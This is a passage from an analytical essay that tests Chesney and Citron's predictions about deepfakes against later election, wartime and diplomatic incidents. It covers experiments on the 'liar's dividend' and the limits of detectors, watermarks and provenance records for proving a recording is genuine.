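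On their account, demand limits misinformation. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, so they will share a clumsy fake that flatters their side and will rarely be persuaded by even a flawless one that favors the other. AI makes fakes easier to produce but no easier to distribute, so the extra supply mostly competes for the attention of the same partisans. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* makes the related argument that other factors shape votes more than AI content does.

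This argument is persuasive about volume, and the Irish and Canadian figures support it. It works less well for the two late fakes, the robocall and the Connolly video. They gave a candidate's own supporters false practical information, that they should not vote or that there was no election to vote in, and people can act on such information without wanting it to be true. Kapoor and Narayanan question whether the robocall fooled many people, since voters had to believe that the president was phoning to ask them not to vote. But a fake news bulletin like the Connolly video is easier to believe. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few hundred dollars also assumes that the forger can find a good impressionist who is willing to help and keep quiet. Finally, Chesney and Citron's forecast could come true with only one well-timed fake, so a low average is weak evidence against it.

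Others reply that nobody has measured the effects well enough to rule them out. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports that researchers found no conclusive evidence that AI content directly altered the outcome of any major election in 2024, but warned that it could erode trust. The Munich Security Conference saw "no reason for complacency" in that year's record, because the tools are becoming more persuasive and AI content more pervasive. *Brave New Ballot*, published by IFES, a non-profit that helps countries run elections, also argues against complacency.

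This reply's statistical point is sound. A survey of 1,312 people has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so it could easily miss a fake that shifted the vote by half a point, which is enough to decide some elections. But the same reasoning could be used to defend a forecast of almost any small effect. It is a reason to keep looking, especially at close races, but not evidence that a fake has already tipped one. As of the US midterms in November 2026, nobody had shown that a deepfake decided an election.

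The volume of fakes seems to have grown since 2024. During that year's elections, AI content made up less than 1 percent of the fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms, according to Meta figures cited by CIVICUS. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has since found that AI fakes account for nearly a quarter of what it checks. These figures are not comparable enough to give a growth rate, because Meta's covers posts across its platforms during elections, while Full Fact's depends on which claims it chooses to check, on any subject. Full Fact's figure does show that fact-checkers now deal with AI fakes routinely, which they did not when Kapoor and Narayanan wrote.

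### War, panic and diplomacy

Chesney and Citron expected armies to use deepfakes as they have always used deception. They compared this to Operation Bodyguard, the Allied effort to mislead Germany about where the D-Day landings would take place. They were also certain that someone would use fakes to support false claims about civilian casualties, which could turn a local population against foreign troops.

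The first famous wartime deepfake appeared on 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when hackers put a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. In it, President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. His head didn't sit properly on his body and the voice was wrong. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake might appear, and Zelensky quickly posted a video dismissing it. The forecast that deepfakes would play a part in armed conflict had come true within three years of publication, but Ukrainian forces kept fighting and the video had no visible military effect. Fakes of Ukrainian lawmakers followed in 2026, which suggests that the failure did not deter propagandists.

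Chesney and Citron cited two earlier scares when discussing public panic. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming missile, and before that a Russian group had invented a chemical disaster in Louisiana and an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. They thought these scares had done limited harm because the facts were easy to check and the claims had no supporting evidence, which a convincing fake would provide.

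In May 2023, an image that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, helped by a verified account that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 share index dipped by about 0.3 percent and recovered within minutes, after the local fire department said that there had been no explosion. The image was not strictly a deepfake, because it showed a building and not a person, but it is still a fair test of the argument. The result was mixed. The image briefly moved the market, but the facts were as easy to check as in the earlier hoaxes, since anyone near the Pentagon could see that it wasn't on fire. The false alarm in Hawaii, which involved no fake media, frightened far more people.

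Chesney and Citron thought a deepfake would harm diplomacy most through its effect on the public. Capable states' intelligence services could usually judge a suspicious recording for themselves, but a fake that enraged voters during a summit might make an agreement politically impossible. They cited the 2017 crisis between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which hackers may have fuelled by planting invented quotes from Qatar's emir on a news site.

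In the best-known diplomatic deepfake since then, an impostor used AI in June 2025 to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor privately contacted at least five people through the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. According to a State Department cable, the impostor was probably after information or access to accounts, which makes the scheme closer to the Arup fraud than to a sabotaged summit. US officials told the Associated Press that the scheme had failed and was not very sophisticated.

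There is no public evidence that any of these fakes changed a military or diplomatic decision. The Zelensky and Pentagon fakes were public, so a large effect would have been hard to miss. The lack of evidence is a weaker reason to rule out an effect from private approaches like the one to the foreign ministers. It is weaker still for battlefield deception of the D-Day kind, because both the deceiver and the deceived would have reasons to keep quiet.

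## Has the liar's dividend appeared?

The incidents in Pikesville, Kyiv and New Hampshire all involved fakes, but the liar's dividend requires only that the public know how convincing fakes have become.

*Deep Fakes* describes two ways a guilty person can deny the truth. One way is to fake evidence, such as a video that seems to contradict the accusation. Chesney and Citron thought this was risky because someone might expose the forgery, but less so when the media are not involved and the accuser has no technical help. The other way is to call a genuine recording a deepfake. No case of faked counter-evidence has become well known, and nearly all the later debate concerns the second method.

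Chesney and Citron also claimed that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes," because warnings that protect people from fakes also teach them to doubt real recordings. They expected partisans to welcome this excuse for doubt, and complaints of "fake news" to become complaints of "deep-fake news."

### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose 100 incriminating recordings of politicians are in circulation and 20 are fake. Someone who knows only this should put the chance that any one recording is fake at 20 percent. Now suppose a forensic check catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real recordings. Two of the 20 fakes pass, and so do 76 of the 80 real recordings. The chance that a recording is fake if it passes is therefore 2 in 78, or about 2.6 percent.

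The general formula, adapted from Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, is:

doubt = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the share of recordings that are fake, s is the share of fakes that the check catches, and f is the share of real recordings that it wrongly flags.

Voters don't know the true value of p, so their doubt depends on the share of recordings they believe to be fake. If warnings have convinced them that 60 of the 100 recordings are fake, they will expect 6 fakes and 38 real recordings to pass the same check. Their doubt about a recording that passes rises to nearly 14 percent, even though the number of fakes hasn't changed. Two online experiments give some support for this. Voters who had been told about deepfakes disbelieved both real and manipulated videos more often, and were no better at telling them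 apart.

The arithmetic also suggests a limit to the liar's dividend, because voters can learn from a denial only if innocent people deny more often than guilty ones do. If everyone caught on tape blames AI, voters learn nothing from the denial and keep whatever doubt they had before.

### Do denials work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on whether such denials help politicians. The researchers recruited 15,287 American adults for five online studies between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. The researchers then showed an invented response. In four of the studies, the politician either stayed silent or claimed that the story was false. Some of these claims stressed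 how hard it is to know what is true, and others blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

In the February 2021 study and its repeat in November 2022, denying a written report raised support by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) compared with silence. In the 2021 study, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 percent with silence to between 32 and 34 percent with a denial. Denying a video brought no clear gain in three of the four tests. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

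Chesney and Citron's forecast was about recordings, so the mostly negative results for video are a problem for it. The results for text show that politicians benefit from calling a true story false, but they are a weaker test of the liar's dividend. Someone who reads a written report has only the reporter's word for it, and politicians could dispute that long before deepfakes existed.

The one exception could be an early sign that public education was having the predicted effect. In the first study, 22 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 8 percent in the repeat. But the repeat also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different pool of participants.

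Comparing a denial with silence also makes the tactic look more effective, since almost any reply might do better than none. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues compared three replies to a written report: an apology, a plain denial, and a denial that invoked misinformation. The denial that invoked misinformation did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations. It did better than the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the dividend is what awareness of fakes adds to an ordinary lie, this was the only one of the five studies that measured it directly, and it found no clear evidence of one. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may also work better now than they used to, which their study could not test.

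It is also unclear why the denials worked. In three of the studies, the denials did not significantly reduce belief in the scandal, even though support for the politician generally rose. It looks as if supporters took any excuse to stay loyal. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes a similar pattern in experiments from autumn 2020, in which people were more likely to doubt a scandal that hurt their own party.

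But loyalty can't be the whole explanation. When Schiff and colleagues asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the words, a denial lowered belief from 44 percent to about 35 percent. Denials that blamed opponents also raised support by 0.17 standard deviations among people from the other party, compared with 0.28 among the politician's own party. So denials probably create some real doubt as well as giving supporters an excuse, both of which Chesney and Citron had expected.

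General trust in the media was no lower after a denial than after silence. But it was lower after a denial than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporters were right.

A later experiment did find a liar's dividend when the video was real. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed each of 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state legislators slurring their words, and asked them to imagine seeing it online with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the legislator either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the two legislators' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 out of 7, while those who read the apology rated both at 3.0.

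This is a large difference, but comparing a denial with an apology favors the liar. An apology confirms the accusation, so some of the gap may come from the damage done by confessing. Belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the effect. Most participants were students, and they judged foreign politicians they had little reason to know or care about.

The fieldwork for this experiment took place in early 2024, before the current generation of video tools, and there seems to be no published experiment on denials with more recent fieldwork. There is some evidence that deepfakes have become harder to spot. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed participants five-second silent clips of someone speaking. Participants spotted 52.6 percent of the AI-generated clips, compared with 70 to 75 percent in two earlier collections of deepfakes. They also mistook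 about a quarter of the real clips for fakes, although no politician had claimed the clips were fake. However, participants were looking for fakes, so they were probably more suspicious than someone scrolling through the news.

### Real recordings called fake

A case is a real example of the liar's dividend only if the recording was authentic, someone claimed it was AI-made, and the denial helped the person it was meant to protect. This benefit is the hardest condition to establish.

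The tactic is older than the word "deepfake" and doesn't require the technology. Schiff and colleagues recount that in early 2017, Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, called recordings of him insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes," although experts had confirmed they were real. He won re-election in 2019, though the denial may not have helped him.

Courts have not been very receptive to claims that recordings might be deepfakes. In 2023, the family of a driver who had died while using Tesla's Autopilot wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded claims he had made about the system. Tesla's lawyers replied that they couldn't vouch for the recordings because Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called this argument deeply troubling and tentatively ordered him to testify. Two men tried over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol also suggested that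 video of them might be AI-generated, but courts convicted both.

In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him and two other men was AI-generated, and argued that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate. Investigations found that the recording was authentic. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) examined 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's post and found that 91.4 percent expressed distrust, while only 1.9 percent expressed belief. Some commenters pointed out that the recording had overlapping voices, local jargon and inside jokes, which they thought AI could not yet produce.

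The sample can't measure Sudanese opinion as a whole, because popular comments reflect who follows Ardol and what those followers enjoy. Mohamed also counted distrust of anything in the post, not just of the claim about AI. Still, if the denial had persuaded many people, more than two of the 105 comments would probably have shown it.

In several of the best-known cases, someone other than the person recorded gained from calling the recording fake. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a New Year video at the end of 2018 after months of illness abroad. Opponents called it a deepfake, and a week later soldiers attempted a coup, which failed within hours. Later forensic tests found no evidence of manipulation. Schiff and colleagues say the allegation helped spur the coup, but the soldiers also had doubts about Bongo's fitness to govern.

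Something similar happened in Sudan's civil war, where supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead. They dismissed new footage of him as AI-generated, though some claimed instead that he had a twin. Mohamed cites a survey in which 47.4 percent of 378 people who had seen a later video of Hemedti either disbelieved it or were unsure. This is the strongest sign in any of these cases that many people doubted authentic footage, though wishful thinking and the competing theories must account for some of the doubt.

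According to the encyclopaedia entry *Liar's dividend*, AI-generated videos had become so common during the Iran war of 2026 that people took real ones for fakes, including one of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu's. In March he posted what *The New York Times* called a "proof of life" video. The doubt harmed Netanyahu, whereas Chesney and Citron concentrated on people who use it to deny their own words and deeds. They paid less attention to what those people's enemies could gain from it.

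Donald Trump's case fits their description better. In September 2025, reporters asked him about an authentic video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. He said it was probably AI, although his press office had already indicated that it was real. He also joked that he might blame AI if something really bad happened. The incident was too trivial for the denial to gain him much.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, gave a vaguer denial. After riots in October 2026, he accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated imagery and false narratives but did not identify the images, according to *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026). He may well have been right about some of them, but nobody can check without knowing which images he meant.

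People have tried the tactic, as Chesney and Citron predicted, but none of these cases clearly shows a guilty person benefiting from it. The list would omit a completely successful denial, because everyone would believe the recording was fake and it would not be listed as authentic. Some disputes remain unresolved, such as those over sex videos that allegedly show politicians in Malaysia and Brazil.

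### Proving that a recording is real

Chesney and Citron thought it would be "foolish" to rely on technology to debunk fakes at scale, and so far they have been right. Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors on AI videos of people speaking in public. Each detector's score was how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best detector scored 69.7 percent, and several were close to guessing. When set to miss fakes at the same rate as it flagged real videos, the best detector was wrong about 36 percent of the time. In the worked example, a check with that error rate would reduce doubt from 20 percent to about 12 percent, instead of to 2.6 percent.

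These detectors were trained on an older set of face-swap videos, so the test shows how badly they handle new material. Regular updates help. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system that scored 94.7 percent on an older collection of face videos and 86.7 percent on a harder one from 2025. But even a good detector sometimes flags a genuine recording as fake, which gives a liar a technical report to cite.

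Watermarks are more reliable when they are present. In October 2026, a video of a police officer freeing a bear cub went viral. OpenAI's Verify tool found an invisible SynthID watermark in it, which showed that it was made with OpenAI's tools, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026). But a missing watermark doesn't prove that a recording is real, since a forger may have used a tool that adds none. Watermarks are therefore not much use to someone whose genuine recording a politician has called AI-generated.

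A provenance record, data attached to or hidden in a file to show where it came from, can directly support a genuine recording. Under the main technical standard, C2PA, a camera can attach a signed record of the device, the time and any later edits. Chesney and Citron expected such systems to be of limited use until one was ubiquitous and the big platforms adopted it. Darapaneni and colleagues report that coverage is still low as of 2026, and anyone can strip the record from a file. New government rules mainly help to identify fakes rather than support genuine recordings. India has required platforms to label synthetic media and embed permanent markers in it since February 2026, and EU rules on disclosing deepfakes took effect in August.

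Wider signing would also make real recordings that lack a signature easier to doubt. Suppose that cameras sign 90 percent of the real recordings in the worked example and that nobody can forge a signature. Doubt about the signed recordings disappears. But among the unsigned recordings that pass the 90 percent check, only about 8 are real and 2 are fake, so doubt about them rises back to 21 percent. This would hurt people with old phones and witnesses who received a video through an app that removed the signed record.

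This matters particularly in war crimes cases, where the evidence may be a video that has passed through many hands. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, argues that a missing C2PA record should not be fatal to such evidence at the International Criminal Court. He points out that even a valid record doesn't prove that the event happened as the video suggests.

Dashti proposes a procedure for objections that a recording might be AI-made. The side presenting the recording must first give basic evidence of its authenticity and origin. The objector must then give a specific reason to doubt that recording, and saying "this could be fake" is not enough. If the reason is good, the judges order a closer examination in proportion to the problem. Detector results and provenance records count as evidence but are not conclusive.

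The obvious objection is that a defendant should not have to prove anything. Dashti replies that the objector only has to justify a closer look, and that the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. He would also keep the threshold low, because a poorer defendant may have no access to the original file or to an expert. This seems a sensible compromise, but it is a proposal, and the court has not yet ruled on a deepfake objection. In 2025, the committee that advises on federal evidence rules in the United States considered a similar draft, which would make the objector produce evidence of fabrication before the other side had to show that the recording was probably authentic. The committee held the draft in reserve.

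Chesney and Citron also predicted immutable life logs, which could give someone an alibi against a deepfake. Wearable devices would collect the data, and a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, would protect it. The company selling the service would also need agreements with social networks so that it could show people the alibi quickly. Chesney and Citron worried that anyone who refused to keep such a log would seem to have something to hide.

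No such service seems to have become a profitable business. Companies sell wearable recorders, but as memory aids and note-takers. Eric Eiswert, the Maryland principal, had good reason to want such a service, since it took months to clear him. But a log can easily refute a fake only if the fake is set at a particular time and place. The fake recording of Eiswert could have been from almost any private conversation, so to refute it he would have needed a complete record of everything he said, and his colleagues would have had to accept being recorded too.
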